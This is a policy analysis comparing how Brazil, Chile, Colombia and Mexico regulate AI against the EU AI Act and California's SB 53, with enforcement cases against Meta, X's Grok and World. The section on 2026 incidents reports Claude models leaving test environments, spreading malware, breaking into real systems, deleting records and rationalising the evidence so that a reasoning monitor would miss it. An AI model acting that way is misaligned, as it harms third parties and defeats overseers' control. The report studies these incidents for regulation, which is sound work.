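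Holding the forums in 2027 would leave the present Chamber very little time. Its last ordinary session runs from February to the end of April, Mexicans elect a new Chamber in June, and the new deputies take their seats in September. If the coalition loses its two-thirds majority, it will need opposition votes to amend Article 73. It could still pass a federal AI law with a simple majority if its lawyers accept the argument that fraction XVII already covers AI.

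## Do any of these laws and bills address the risks of frontier models?

Only Brazil's AI bill has specific rules for the most capable models. It would make their developers document tests and remaining risks before a commercial launch, and report serious incidents. It sets no technical threshold, does not require developers to protect their models from theft, and mostly leaves out models that a company uses only internally. The Chilean and Colombian bills regulate uses of AI, and Mexico's Senate draft relies on a vague ban on dangerous autonomous systems. None of the four countries has a law in force aimed at these risks.

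### The risks, and what happened in 2026

Frontier models could help with cyberattacks or weapons, or act outside human control. A law that sorts AI by intended use has trouble addressing these risks, because they come from what a model can do, and no company sells a model for such purposes.

Some misuse of frontier models is already happening. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations between December 2025 and August 2026 in which people tried to use its Claude models for purposes including cyberattacks, fraud, surveillance, influence campaigns and biological misuse.

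In other cases nobody intended any harm. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had got into the real systems of three organisations during tests. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January.

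An outside partner had built all the tests, in which Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public repository most Python software is installed from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

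Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In September, after a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation. When researchers replayed the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model usually continued its attack and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no goals beyond the assigned task, so this was a fairly mild case of a model acting outside human control.

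The investigation also showed the limits of testing and monitoring. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed misbehaviour this serious, so a law that relied only on such checks would have missed it too. One type of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

### What the EU and California require

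The EU AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Such a risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities, could seriously affect public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and can spread widely through products built on the model. A model is presumed to have these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Ten thousand Nvidia H100s, chips commonly used to train AI, would reach that number in about a month at 40 per cent of their top speed.

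The threshold is a convenient proxy for risk because developers can estimate the computing power a model will use before training ends. It is also crude, since better methods can produce a dangerous model with less computing power. The European Commission can therefore designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model poses no such risk. A code of practice, which companies may sign to show compliance, names four risks to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

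These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The EU's postponement of its high-risk rules did not affect them.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on openness. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure, and places most duties on developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars, who must publish a safety framework and follow it. The law targets "catastrophic risk", the risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars of damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight,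 or evading human control. Penalties can reach a million dollars per violation.

The table describes both laws using seven questions that can also be asked about the Latin American texts. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's permission.

| Question | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Are models covered apart from their uses? | Yes (Arts. 51–55) | Yes |
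| Is there a capability or compute threshold? | Advanced capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations (Art. 51) | More than 10^26 operations |
| Must developers test for dangerous capabilities? | Yes, including simulated attacks (Art. 55) | They must publish how they assess catastrophic risk, and summarise the results |
| Must they report serious incidents? | Yes, without undue delay (Art. 55) | Yes, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
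| Must they secure model weights? | Yes (Art. 55) | They must publish and follow security practices for unreleased weights |
| Are models used only inside the company covered? | Mostly not | Partly: large developers report on risks from internal use |
| Can an authority halt a release? | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model (Art. 93) | No |

### The same questions in Latin America

The table below covers Brazil's Senate text, Chile's two competing versions, Colombia's lapsed government bill and the Mexican Senate's draft. The article numbers for Chile's older version come from Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia's *Proyecto de ley de inteligencia artificial* (2024), the bill as President Boric filed it. The Chamber of Deputies later cut and renumbered that bill, but judging by the critique from Amunátegui and colleagues, its changes did not solve the problem of general-purpose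 models. The entries for the substitute follow press accounts, including Olmos and Rivera. The Mexican entries follow El Cronista's description and have no article numbers because senators were still drafting the bill in October 2026.

| Question | Brazil, PL 2338/2023 | Chile, Boric's bill | Chile, Kast's substitute | Colombia, PL 043/2025 | Mexico, Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models apart from uses? | Yes (Arts. 29–30) | No (Art. 5) | No such rule reported | Barely: "developer" includes makers of models (Art. 4.9), but the tiers depend on use (Art. 5) | No such rule reported |
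| Threshold? | No number; "systemic risk" (Art. 4) | No | None reported | No (Art. 5) | Only "capable of causing serious harm" |
| Dangerous-capability tests? | Partly: tests for foreseeable risks (Art. 30) | No; risk management for high-risk systems (Art. 8) | None reported | No; impact assessment for high-risk systems (Art. 6) | None reported |
| Incident reports? | Yes (Art. 42) | Optional (Art. 13) | None reported | None in the risk rules (Arts. 5–6) | None reported |
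| Secure weights? | No specific duty | No; general cybersecurity for high-risk systems (Art. 8) | None reported | No specific duty in the risk rules (Arts. 5–6) | None reported |
| Internal models? | Mostly not (Art. 1) | Mostly not (Art. 2) | Unclear | In principle (Art. 2) | Unclear |
| Halt a release? | Suspension as a penalty (Art. 50) | Operator must withdraw a non-compliant high-risk system (Art. 9); the agency can only fine (Art. 25) | No prior authorisation; penalties left to other laws | Suspension by other authorities (Art. 7) | Closure of a service as a penalty |

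Boric's bill leaves a gap by placing few duties on companies that sell only models. It defines a "technology provider" as a business that supplies models, software or trained data to the company using an AI system, but its list of "operators", who bear the duties and fines, does not include technology providers. A company that sells only a model would have to help its customer withdraw a faulty high-risk system, where appropriate. The same company would count as an operator if it also offered its own chatbot.

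The bill's risk management also depends on the purpose a provider declares. If the declared purpose is to answer customers' questions, the provider has to reduce the chance of failure in that role. The bill mentions reasonably foreseeable misuse only in its rule on human oversight of high-risk systems. A provider could comply without checking whether the model can write malicious software.

Colombia's bill has the broadest scope. It covers design, training and testing, and applies to systems that affect people in Colombia even if the developer is abroad. But this scope adds little, because the main duties apply to high-risk uses and fall on the organisations that use the systems. Article 5, as printed in the Gaceta del Congreso, also gives priority to "known and demonstrable" risks over "purely speculative" ones. This priority is sensible when officials have limited time, but a ministry could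 have used it in 2025 to dismiss the idea that a model might attack strangers during a test. That would be much harder after the 2026 incidents.

### Brazil's articles on systemic risk

Brazil's bill defines systemic risk as the potential for a general-purpose or generative system to cause harm that significantly affects individual and social fundamental rights. Unlike the EU's definition, it does not refer to advanced capabilities or public security, which makes it too broad in some cases and too narrow in others.

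A popular chatbot that gave women worse career advice than men could pose a systemic risk under this definition, even if it was far too weak to help with a cyberattack. Other parts of the bill already deal with such discrimination. A very capable model with few users might fall outside the definition, because its developer could argue that it had no significant effect on anyone's rights.

Brazil's bill would probably cover the risk of a model helping someone make weapons. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon, for example, threatens the rights to life and health, which Brazil's constitution protects. However, the bill does not name this risk, so a developer could overlook it without breaking an explicit rule. The ban on autonomous weapons in Article 13 covers a different risk, weapons that choose and attack targets themselves.

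Loss of control is harder to fit into the definition, which depends on a model's effects on people. A model that attacked a hospital without instructions would be covered, but one that disabled its own monitoring during training might not be if it had harmed nobody. A regulator would want that kind of warning before something worse happened. The simplest solution would be to list weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control in the bill, as the EU's code does.

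Article 29 requires developers of general-purpose and generative systems to assess their risk, including any systemic risk. This is an exception to the Senate's decision to make preliminary assessments voluntary. If a developer finds a systemic risk, Article 30 requires it to do the following before a commercial launch:

- describe the model;
- document the tests and analyses it used to identify and manage foreseeable risks;
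- document the risks that it could not remove;
- use only lawfully collected data, and publish a summary of the training data;
- design the system to use less energy and fewer resources;
- give other companies technical documentation and clear instructions.

The last item came from Senator Alessandro Vieira, who also got generative systems included in Article 30, according to the Senado Federal's committee minutes. The rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, rejected four amendments to limit the rules for general-purpose and generative AI because the text already applied those rules only to systems with systemic risk. His decision preserved the chapter but made the definition of systemic risk even more important, since a developer that finds no such risk avoids Article 30 altogether. A compute threshold would give the data-protection authority, the ANPD, an easy way to check that finding.

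Article 30 requires a good deal of paperwork but sets few safety standards for models. A developer could record that its model helps beginners carry out cyberattacks and that it had found no remedy, then release the model anyway. The ANPD could suspend the system later, but only as a penalty for breaking the law, which the developer might not have done. The EU Act goes further by requiring developers to reduce systemic risks.

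Brazil's text is stronger on models that anyone can download. Article 30 applies even if the developer releases the model under a free and open-source licence, whereas Boric's bill largely exempts open-source components unless a provider includes them in a high-risk system. The words "before a commercial launch" could create a loophole, because a company that gives its model away might say the release is not commercial. Deputies could close it by deleting "commercial".

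The Senate also added a clause requiring the new oversight system to study periodically whether the law needs updating. The clause followed a debate about "interactive AI", which Gomes considered too complex to regulate without further study. The oversight system could use these periodic studies to recommend a compute threshold, but Congress would have to adopt it.

### How the 2026 incidents would have fared

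Even the two model laws, California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, might not have covered these incidents. Under SB 53, a reportable incident generally involves death, injury, catastrophic harm or a model deceiving its developer to escape controls. Anthropic reported none of these, so California probably could not have required a report. The EU's code of practice comes closer to covering the incidents, because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but Anthropic could still have argued that tests before release fell outside the AI Act.

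Now suppose that one of the 15 systems that installed the Mythos 5 package belonged to a clinic in the country whose bill applied.

In Brazil, Anthropic would first argue that Article 1 exempts research and testing done before a product reaches the market. The ANPD could reply that the exemption was meant for tests that stay in the laboratory and does not excuse a developer from data-protection law. If the bill applied, the clinic's case would probably be reportable under Article 42, which covers serious security incidents. Opus 4.7's mass download of user data would be an even clearer case, because it seriously violated people's privacy. Article 30 would probably not have prevented either incident, since both happened during tests of the kind a developer would document to comply with it.

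Laws that require developers to test for dangerous capabilities have a general weakness, which is that the tests themselves can be dangerous. A realistic hacking test, for example, uses a model without its usual safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an incident in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online. A good law would therefore also require secure test environments, but none of the Latin American texts does so for frontier models.

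Boric's bill might cover this case. It exempts testing before a product reaches the market, but not testing "in real conditions". The clinic could argue that the test met that description once the model was on the open internet, even though nobody had planned it that way. The case would also fit the bill's broad definition of a serious incident, which includes property damage and events that could have caused harm but didn't.

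The consequences would be weak, though. Anyone who identifies a serious incident "may" report it to the data-protection agency, but doesn't have to. The company would have to notify the people affected within 72 hours of learning of the incident, but the bill doesn't list failure to do so as a punishable breach. The clinic could sue for damages. The agency could also demand information from the company and summon its staff, which would be useful because Anthropic changed its explanation of the incidents within weeks. CNN Chile describes the current version of the bill as limited to operators domiciled in Chile, so it might not apply to Anthropic.

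Under Kast's substitute, the clinic would depend on other laws. Chile's 2024 cybersecurity law requires providers of essential services to alert the national cybersecurity agency within three hours of learning of a significant incident. This strict duty falls on the victim, however, and the clinic might see only a suspicious software package, while the developer would have the full record of what its model did and which other systems it had entered.

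Colombia's bill would have covered the incident, because its scope includes testing and harm to people in the country. Under its principles, developers had to avoid harm "at all costs". But the authority was to draw its list of high-risk uses from specified areas, and hacking exercises were not among them. Anthropic could have argued that it did not have to carry out an impact assessment, and a principle without a specific duty would have been a weak basis for a fine.

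Mexico's draft might have led to the harshest result, because a regulator could easily use the draft's ban on dangerous autonomous systems to order the Mythos 5 service to close. But the ban could apply equally to an AI agent that a company had tested carefully, so it would give developers little reason to take precautions.

### Should countries without frontier developers leave this to others?

The four countries have good reasons to leave most of the work of addressing these risks to Europe and the United States. None is known to have a company that trains frontier models. Testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon takes rare expertise, and the authorities in these countries already lack staff for simpler tasks. Colombian participants in the Mesa de Trabajo Multiactor doubted that their science ministry could supervise even ordinary high-risk systems. If a developer has already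 tested a model to sell it in Europe, a second round of tests in Santiago or Bogotá would probably find little new. It might also delay the model's release there or lead the company not to offer it.

A compute threshold would exempt small developers from frontier rules, so the objection from supporters of local innovation that strict rules could hurt these developers is weak here. Latam-GPT, a regional project led from Chile, builds on a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta. Training that model on about 15 trillion tokens took roughly 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU threshold. Brazil's definition of systemic risk gives small developers less certainty because it has no numerical threshold.

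The main argument for acting is that frontier models can harm these countries even if they were built elsewhere. In February 2026, the security company Gambit Security reported that a hacker had used Claude to attack Mexican government agencies and steal tax and voter records. Some agencies said they had found no breach. Attacks also cross borders easily. In September 2023, a ransomware attack on one internet company, IFX Networks, disrupted Colombia's courts and health ministry as well as Chile's public procurement website. That attack is not known to have involved AI, but it shows how much damage attackers could do if AI made them more productive.

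Companies report incidents to California's emergency services office under SB 53 and to the European Commission under the EU Act. Neither law gives Brazilian or Mexican cybersecurity agencies a right to see these reports. Companies may choose to warn victims abroad, and Anthropic says it notified everyone affected by its incidents. Governments should not have to rely on voluntary warnings, especially from less careful companies.

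Openly downloadable models make the problem harder. If a company runs a model on its own servers, it can watch for abuse, close accounts and withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy and remove the safeguards. A Chilean order to halt the release could not recall copies already downloaded. The country where the developer works has the best chance to act, but it may have no suitable law. Brazil's decision to include open-source models in Article 30 is sound, but the rule would do little against a developer with no business in Brazil. For these models, the better protection is to strengthen security at the hospitals, banks and ministries that attackers are likely to target.

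The fact that these countries bear some of the harm therefore justifies a duty to report incidents, but not copying the whole EU system. Such a duty would cost little and would not require a national testing laboratory. A company that offers a frontier model in one of these countries would have to tell the national cybersecurity agency when one of its models had entered someone else's system without permission. The duty should apply during tests and internal use, whether or not anyone is injured. Foreign companies might not obey, but large developers already have staff who prepare such reports for Europe and California.

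Brazil could do this with small changes to its bill. Deputies would need to extend Article 42 to incidents during testing and list unauthorised access by an AI system as a reason to report. They could also require the ANPD to pass the reports to cybersecurity officials, who would be better placed to warn other possible victims.

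## Can these countries make foreign AI companies comply?

Brazil has repeatedly used existing laws to make foreign technology companies change their practices. In 2024 its data-protection authority, the ANPD, stopped Meta for two months from training AI on Brazilians' posts, and the Supreme Court blocked the social network X until it obeyed the court's orders. The other three countries have done less, though Colombia has ordered an iris-scanning project to close and Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete a customer's brain recordings. The fines in the AI bills are too small to deter a large developer, so compliance depends heavily on whether an authority can suspend a service.

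### Which foreign companies the bills cover

A law can apply to companies established in the country, to any company that offers a system there, or to any system whose output people use there. The last rule is the broadest. For example, a firm in Texas might rank job applicants for a copper mine in Antofagasta, Chile, and email the list to the mine. The last rule would cover the firm's system because the mine uses its output in Chile, even though the firm has no office and sells no software there.

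Chile's 2024 bill would cover the Texan firm. In the text from the Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia, Article 2 covers any provider that puts an AI system on the Chilean market, as well as providers and implementers based abroad when somebody uses the system's output in Chile. It would cover importers, distributors and authorised representatives only if they are domiciled in Chile. However, CNN Chile reports that the version now in the Senate covers only operators domiciled in Chile. Most likely, CNN Chile's summary merged several clauses, but the deputies may have narrowed the scope when they shortened the bill. If they did, senators should reverse the change.

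Colombia's lapsed bill would also have applied to foreign developers whose systems affected people in the country. The Brazilian Senate's text appears to have no explicit rule on foreign companies. Brazil's data-protection law, the LGPD, has one, which covers any company that collects data in Brazil or offers goods or services to people there. Deputies could avoid a lawsuit by copying that rule into the AI bill. No rule on scope has been reported for the Mexican Senate's draft.

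A company can more easily ignore a fine from a country where it has no staff or assets. The EU AI Act therefore requires foreign providers of high-risk systems and general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU. Chile's 2024 bill defines such a representative, but the government's article-by-article summary mentions no duty to appoint one.

### What the fines would cost a large developer

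The highest fine in Chile's bill is 20,000 monthly tax units. Each unit was worth 72,802 pesos in December 2026, so the fine comes to 1,456,040,000 pesos, or about 1.4 million US dollars. The table compares this and the other maximum fines with OpenAI's 2025 revenue of about 13 billion dollars, or 1.5 million an hour.

| Law or bill | Maximum fine | Share of 13 billion dollars | Time OpenAI needed to earn it |
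|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia, PL 043/2025 | About 1 million dollars | 0.008% | 40 minutes |
| Chile, AI bill | About 1.4 million dollars | 0.01% | Just under an hour |
| Brazil, PL 2338/2023 | 50 million reais (about 9 million dollars) | 0.07% | 6 hours |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover (390 million dollars) | 3% | 11 days |

Brazil's second limit, 2 per cent of the group's revenue in the country, protects smaller companies. A developer that earns 1 billion reais in Brazil risks at most 20 million. Above 2.5 billion reais in revenue, the 50 million limit applies instead, so larger companies risk a smaller percentage of their revenue. A developer that earns 10 billion reais in Brazil risks at most 0.5 per cent of it.

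However, the limit applies to each breach, so the total fine for several breaches can exceed it. The LGPD has the same limits, and in August 2026 ANPD (2026) used the law to fine ByteDance, TikTok's owner, 153.7 million reais (about 28 million dollars) for five violations involving children's data. The company had let children watch videos without an account and had failed to stop them from registering, in both cases without a valid legal ground for processing their data. The fine is more than ten thousand times the 14,000 reais that the authority once demanded from a small company called Telekall, the case with which Ávila (2026) contrasts it in *Como a multa de R$ 14 mil à Telekall escalou*.

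ByteDance also had to delete the data it had collected unlawfully, and it agreed to a compliance plan. Accounts of users under 16 will start with the strictest privacy settings, which only a parent can relax, and people in Brazil without an account will see no advertisements. These changes probably matter more to the company than the fine, which it could still appeal. The case was slow. The ANPD's inspectors had already set out the violations in a technical note in 2024.

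### Meta's training data

In June 2024 Meta changed its privacy policy to let it train AI on "publicly available" information from its users. On 2 July the ANPD ordered it to suspend the practice in all its products, and the order also protected people who had no account, according to Campos Thomaz's *ANPD orders precautionary suspension of processing of personal data* (2024). Meta had five working days to comply or pay 50,000 reais (about 8,900 dollars) a day. *Meta training AI models on citizen data gets a hard não* (2024) compared the fine with the company's profit of 12.3 billion dollars in the first quarter of that year, which works out to about 8,900 dollars every six seconds.

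Meta said it had a legitimate interest in using the data. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil* gives the ANPD's reasons for rejecting this. Photos and posts can reveal someone's religion, politics or sexuality, which makes them sensitive data, so legitimate interest could not justify using them. People also had no reason to expect Meta to train AI on pictures they had shared with friends years earlier. Meta had told Europeans about the change by email and in its apps, but Brazilians had to find it in the privacy centre and then go through eight steps to opt out. The policy did not explain how the training served children's interests, as Brazilian law requires.

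Meta asked the ANPD to lift the order. The ANPD refused on 10 July because Meta had promised improvements without giving dates or evidence, but it allowed another five working days for a proper plan. Meta switched off its generative AI features in Brazil that month. On 30 August, after receiving the plan, the ANPD let Meta resume training on adults' data but kept the ban for users under 18. Meta began notifying Brazilians on 3 September and let them refuse the use of their data, according to Reuters' *Meta to inform Brazilians how it uses their personal data* (2024). Its AI assistant launched in Brazil in October.

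The order worked, but the result was a compromise. Brazilians received the kind of notice Europeans had already received, and Meta could use the posts of every adult who did not object. The ANPD postponed the larger question of whether legitimate interest can justify AI training. It also left unclear whether Meta had trained on Brazilians' data before the suspension, and what should happen to any such data. Removing information from a trained model is difficult, so an authority has to act early for such an order to have its full effect.

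### Grok's sexual images

In January 2026, users of X were asking Grok, the network's built-in chatbot, to undress women and children in photographs, and the results appeared publicly. Erika Hilton, a federal deputy, complained to the ANPD, as did a consumer institute and a children's rights group.

Brazil had no AI law, so the authority's inspectors applied data protection law. Their technical note (ANPD, 2026) reasoned that an artificial image of an identifiable person is personal data, and that generating one therefore requires a legal ground. X had none, because people had not published their photographs for use in pornography. The inspectors accepted that the user types the request, but held that X could not claim to be neutral because it had built the tool into its own network. This reasoning lets a data authority act against many deepfakes without waiting for Congress. It would not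 cover a sexual image of an invented child, which only criminal law can address.

The inspectors also tested free versions of Grok between 9 and 16 January, using photographs of a colleague. When they asked for nude images of a named person without supplying a photograph, the tool blurred the results and would not remove the blur. When they uploaded a photograph, it changed the person's clothes and produced a sexualised scene. In an earlier inquiry, X had rated Grok's safety risks as minimal, but the safeguards X described covered only text.

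Federal prosecutors (the MPF) and the national consumer secretariat (Senacon) joined the case. In their joint recommendation with ANPD, MPF relied on the constitution, Senacon on the consumer code and ANPD on data-protection law. On 20 January they gave the company 30 days to set up procedures for finding and removing the images. X replied that it had deleted thousands of posts, Firstpost reported. *X Tried to Sidestep Brazil's Inquiry on AI Deepfakes* (Dias, 2026) reports that the company also argued that its Brazilian subsidiary, its American parent X Corp. and Grok's operator xAI were separate companies, and that Grok's account was a user like any other.

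The argument about separate companies is weak, at least for X Corp. In its compliance plan for Brazil's 2026 elections, X (2026) stated that Brazilian users' contract is with X Corp., and the plan covers Grok as well as the social network.

On 11 February the three bodies rejected X's measures because the company had supplied no evidence that they worked and preliminary tests still produced sexualised images. The ANPD and Senacon ordered X to prevent such images in every version of Grok and to document its corrections within five working days. The prosecutors demanded monthly reports with figures on removals and suspended accounts, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Protection Authority, Federal Public Prosecutor's Office, and National Consumer Secretariat* (2026). The authorities threatened fines but are not known to have imposed any. In late November the ANPD, the justice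 ministry and the federal police were still checking platforms' safeguards against AI images of child abuse, and reports of sexual exploitation were rising, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Brasil cobra plataformas para barrar criação de imagens de violência sexual infantil* (2026).

### World's iris scans

World, a project co-founded by OpenAI head Sam Altman, photographs people's irises with a spherical device to prove that each account belongs to a different person. It has paid participants in cryptocurrency. It scanned the eyes of several hundred thousand Brazilians within a few months of its launch in São Paulo in November 2024.

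In January 2025 the ANPD ordered Tools for Humanity, the company behind the project, to stop paying Brazilians for scans. Iris data are biometric and therefore sensitive, so the company needed free and specific consent. The ANPD thought payment could distort the choice of people who needed the money. Tools for Humanity appealed, then paused scanning in Brazil in February. The ANPD upheld the ban on payments in March. The ANPD's *Ata de Circuito Deliberativo nº 10/2025* (2025), which probably concerns this case, records that three board members sided with the rapporteur and none voted against.

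In October 2025, Colombia's data protection supervisor, the Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio, went further and ordered World's operators to permanently stop processing sensitive data in the country. Law 1581 explicitly gives it this power. It also objected to how the project had obtained consent. The operators could appeal, and it is unclear whether the order still stands.

World was an unusually easy target because it needed scanning devices and staff in shops that inspectors could visit. A chatbot company can serve Colombians from abroad without any of these. To use its power to close such an operation, the Superintendencia would need internet providers, app stores or payment companies to cut the service off.

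### The Supreme Court's block of X

The Supreme Court used internet providers in this way in 2024. Justice Alexandre de Moraes had ordered X to suspend accounts that he linked to disinformation and attacks on democracy. X refused, calling the orders censorship, and closed its Brazilian office on 17 August. Moraes gave X 24 hours to name a legal representative. It did not, so on 30 August he ordered providers to block the network. He relied on Brazil's main internet law, the Marco Civil, and on the rule that a foreign company operating in Brazil must have a representative there. A five-judge panel unanimously upheld the block.

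Moraes also froze the bank accounts of Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite internet company, and transferred about 18 million reais from Starlink and X to pay X's fines. X agreed to comply in the second half of September. It named a representative, suspended the user accounts and paid the remaining fines, which brought the total to about 28 million reais. The network returned on 8 October, after 39 days.

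This is the best evidence of what a large market can force a foreign company to do, since X had more than 20 million users in Brazil and its owner had publicly vowed to resist. But the court could also put pressure on X through Starlink's assets, an option it would not have against most AI developers. The method also did serious harm. Millions of people lost a lawful means of communication, anyone who used a VPN to reach X risked a fine of 50,000 reais a day, and Starlink was penalized for X's disobedience. Blocking a widely used AI model could do even more damage, because banks and hospitals may have built it into their own systems.

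An authority can avoid some of this damage by suspending one feature instead of a whole service. In August 2026 the ANPD suspended live streams on Discord, a chat platform. At a conciliation hearing on 2 September, a federal judge gave the company ten days to propose better protection for users and the government 30 days to study the proposal (Maia, 2026, *Justiça concede prazo de 10 dias para Discord apresentar proposta de melhorias*). The same approach would suit AI products. In the Grok case, for example, an authority could suspend photo editing and leave the chatbot running.

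### Staff and technical skill

The ANPD has taken on a lot of work in a short time. A provisional measure turned it into a regulatory agency in September 2025 and provided for about 200 specialist posts, which take time to fill. *Novo ‘xerife’ das redes no Brasil, agência mira WhatsApp, Instagram, ChatGPT* (Panho, 2026) reports that the agency enforces the children's statute as well as the LGPD, and now checks whether platforms and AI tools, including ChatGPT, follow the Marco Civil. The ANPD says it has also opened a procedure to monitor how AI providers prepare for a 2026 decree on transparency, duty of care and the protection of women online. ANPD (2025) lists AI as one of its four enforcement priorities for 2026 and 2027. PL 2338/2023 would also make the agency coordinate every other AI regulator.

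The authority is building some technical skill through a sandbox for three companies. TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026) lists their products as a security platform for AI agents, a railway management system and a medical tool. A University of São Paulo centre provides expertise, though the first report found that communication between the centre and the companies needed to improve. Officials learn how companies test AI products through the sandbox, which was due to end in December 2026, but none of the three companies is a frontier developer.

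Chile's data-protection agency is only beginning its work. *Proyecto Ley IA* (2025), a presentation on the Santiago Chamber of Commerce's website, says the AI bill would also require the agency to coordinate with the national cybersecurity agency. Colombia's Superintendencia has more than a decade of experience with data protection, but the government's AI bill would have given the main role to the science ministry. In Mexico, a ministry has supervised personal data since Congress abolished INAI.

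None of the four countries is known to have a public body that can test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, as the UK AI Security Institute does. Universities and Chile's national AI centre, CENIA, employ people who can train and evaluate models, but tests for the most dangerous capabilities also require secure facilities and the developer's cooperation. The Grok tests show that officials can prove some harms with a free account and a photograph. Officials could ask for the results of British or European tests for harms that an ordinary user cannot see.

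### Market size and withdrawal

Brazil has about 213 million people, Mexico 130 million, Colombia 53 million and Chile 20 million. If an AI developer made a yearly profit of one dollar per inhabitant in each country, a rule that cost it 25 million dollars a year would take about an eighth of its profit in Brazil, and the developer would probably comply. In Chile the same rule would cost more than the developer earns there, so it might leave. A small country can still enforce rules that are cheap to follow, such as reporting incidents or honouring deletion requests, particularly if the company already does the same elsewhere.

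Companies can also pressure a regulator by withdrawing features. When Meta switched off its AI features in Brazil, a dispute about data became a loss that users could see. This did not work especially well, because the ANPD waited for a satisfactory plan and Meta, with 102 million active Facebook users in Brazil, had good reason to return. Chile or Colombia would find it harder to wait. Possible US trade retaliation makes any order against an American company riskier for all four countries.

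The four countries would have more leverage over foreign AI companies if they acted together. Their combined population of about 416 million is close to the EU's 450 million, although their people have much less to spend. They have no common regulator, but their data authorities have worked together through the Ibero-American Data Protection Network, which began a coordinated inquiry into ChatGPT in May 2023. That inquiry is not known to have led to a penalty. Sharing evidence would be more practical. For instance, Colombian officials could repeat the Grok tests run by Brazil's ANPD in an afternoon if the ANPD shared them.

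Brazil also had help from outside the region in the Grok case. Indonesia and Malaysia restricted access to the chatbot, Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation, and Italy's data authority warned that such images could break European law. Under this pressure, the company announced that it had blocked sexualised images of real people, but only where they are illegal. A country that relies on larger regulators therefore still needs its own clear prohibition.

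## How much of this legislation is copied from abroad?

Chile's 2024 AI bill and Brazil's Senate text borrow heavily from Europe, in places word for word, and some passages come from EU drafts that never became law. Colombia's PL 043/2025 uses the EU's four risk tiers but has weaker bans. The Mexican Senate's draft borrows least from Europe, because it ranks breaches by seriousness instead of ranking uses by risk. Brazil made the largest additions: a chapter of rights for people affected by AI and a duty to pay authors for training data.

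### Why governments adopt other countries' rules

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, introduced the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the EU's ability to set rules for the rest of the world without negotiating them. A company that wants European customers has to follow EU rules, and it often applies them everywhere because one product is cheaper to maintain than two. It may then lobby for the same rules at home, so that local competitors face the same costs.

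Research on how policies spread between countries offers four main explanations:

- Market access: a government matches foreign rules so that its companies can sell abroad more easily.
- Imitation: legislators copy a text because it is prestigious or simply available.
- Learning: they study how a rule has worked elsewhere and keep what succeeded.
- Pressure: another government or a company threatens them with losses.

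Market access explains little about the AI bills. Countries benefit from having data-protection rules similar to the EU's, because the European Commission can declare their protection adequate and let personal data flow there freely. The AI Act has no equivalent provision, and a Chilean firm that sells a hiring program in Spain has to follow the Act whatever Chilean law requires. Under Bradford's account, Google and Meta should have supported Brazil's bill, since they have to comply in Europe anyway, but the news site Brasil de Fato named both among the bill's opponents.

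### The definition of an AI system

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that includes Chile, Colombia and Mexico, revised its definition of an AI system in November 2023. The revised definition describes a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A second sentence adds that systems vary in autonomy and in how far they adapt after deployment. The EU used almost the same words but moved autonomy and adaptiveness into the first sentence.

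Chile's 2024 bill keeps the OECD's two sentences, so it follows the OECD here rather than the EU. The government acknowledged this in the presidential message published by the Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia.

The Chilean deputies' motion of 2023 had used an older European text, the European Commission's proposal of April 2021. The motion, Lagomarsino Guzmán's *Proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial* (2023), wrongly describes that proposal as a regulation that the EU had already adopted. Its definition of AI, a list of techniques such as machine learning, logic-based methods and statistics, comes from the proposal. In an October 2023 presentation, the Universidad de Santiago de Chile (2023) criticised this definition as "static" in a field that changes so quickly. By then, EU negotiators had moved away from the list.

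Brazil's definition changed in a similar way. The bill that Rodrigo Pacheco filed in 2023 referred to machine learning and logic, much like a draft that EU governments had agreed in late 2022. By July 2024 the bill used the OECD's phrase "machine-based system", according to slides from Brazil's internet steering committee (CGI.br, 2024). The Senate's final wording mentions autonomy but leaves out adaptiveness, which should make little practical difference.

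In Colombia, the rapporteurs' report defines an AI system and its life cycle, concepts the OECD also uses. All four countries have endorsed the OECD's AI principles, which probably helps explain why their definitions have become more similar. This part of the borrowing looks like learning, since the Chilean and Brazilian drafters replaced definitions that experts had found too narrow.
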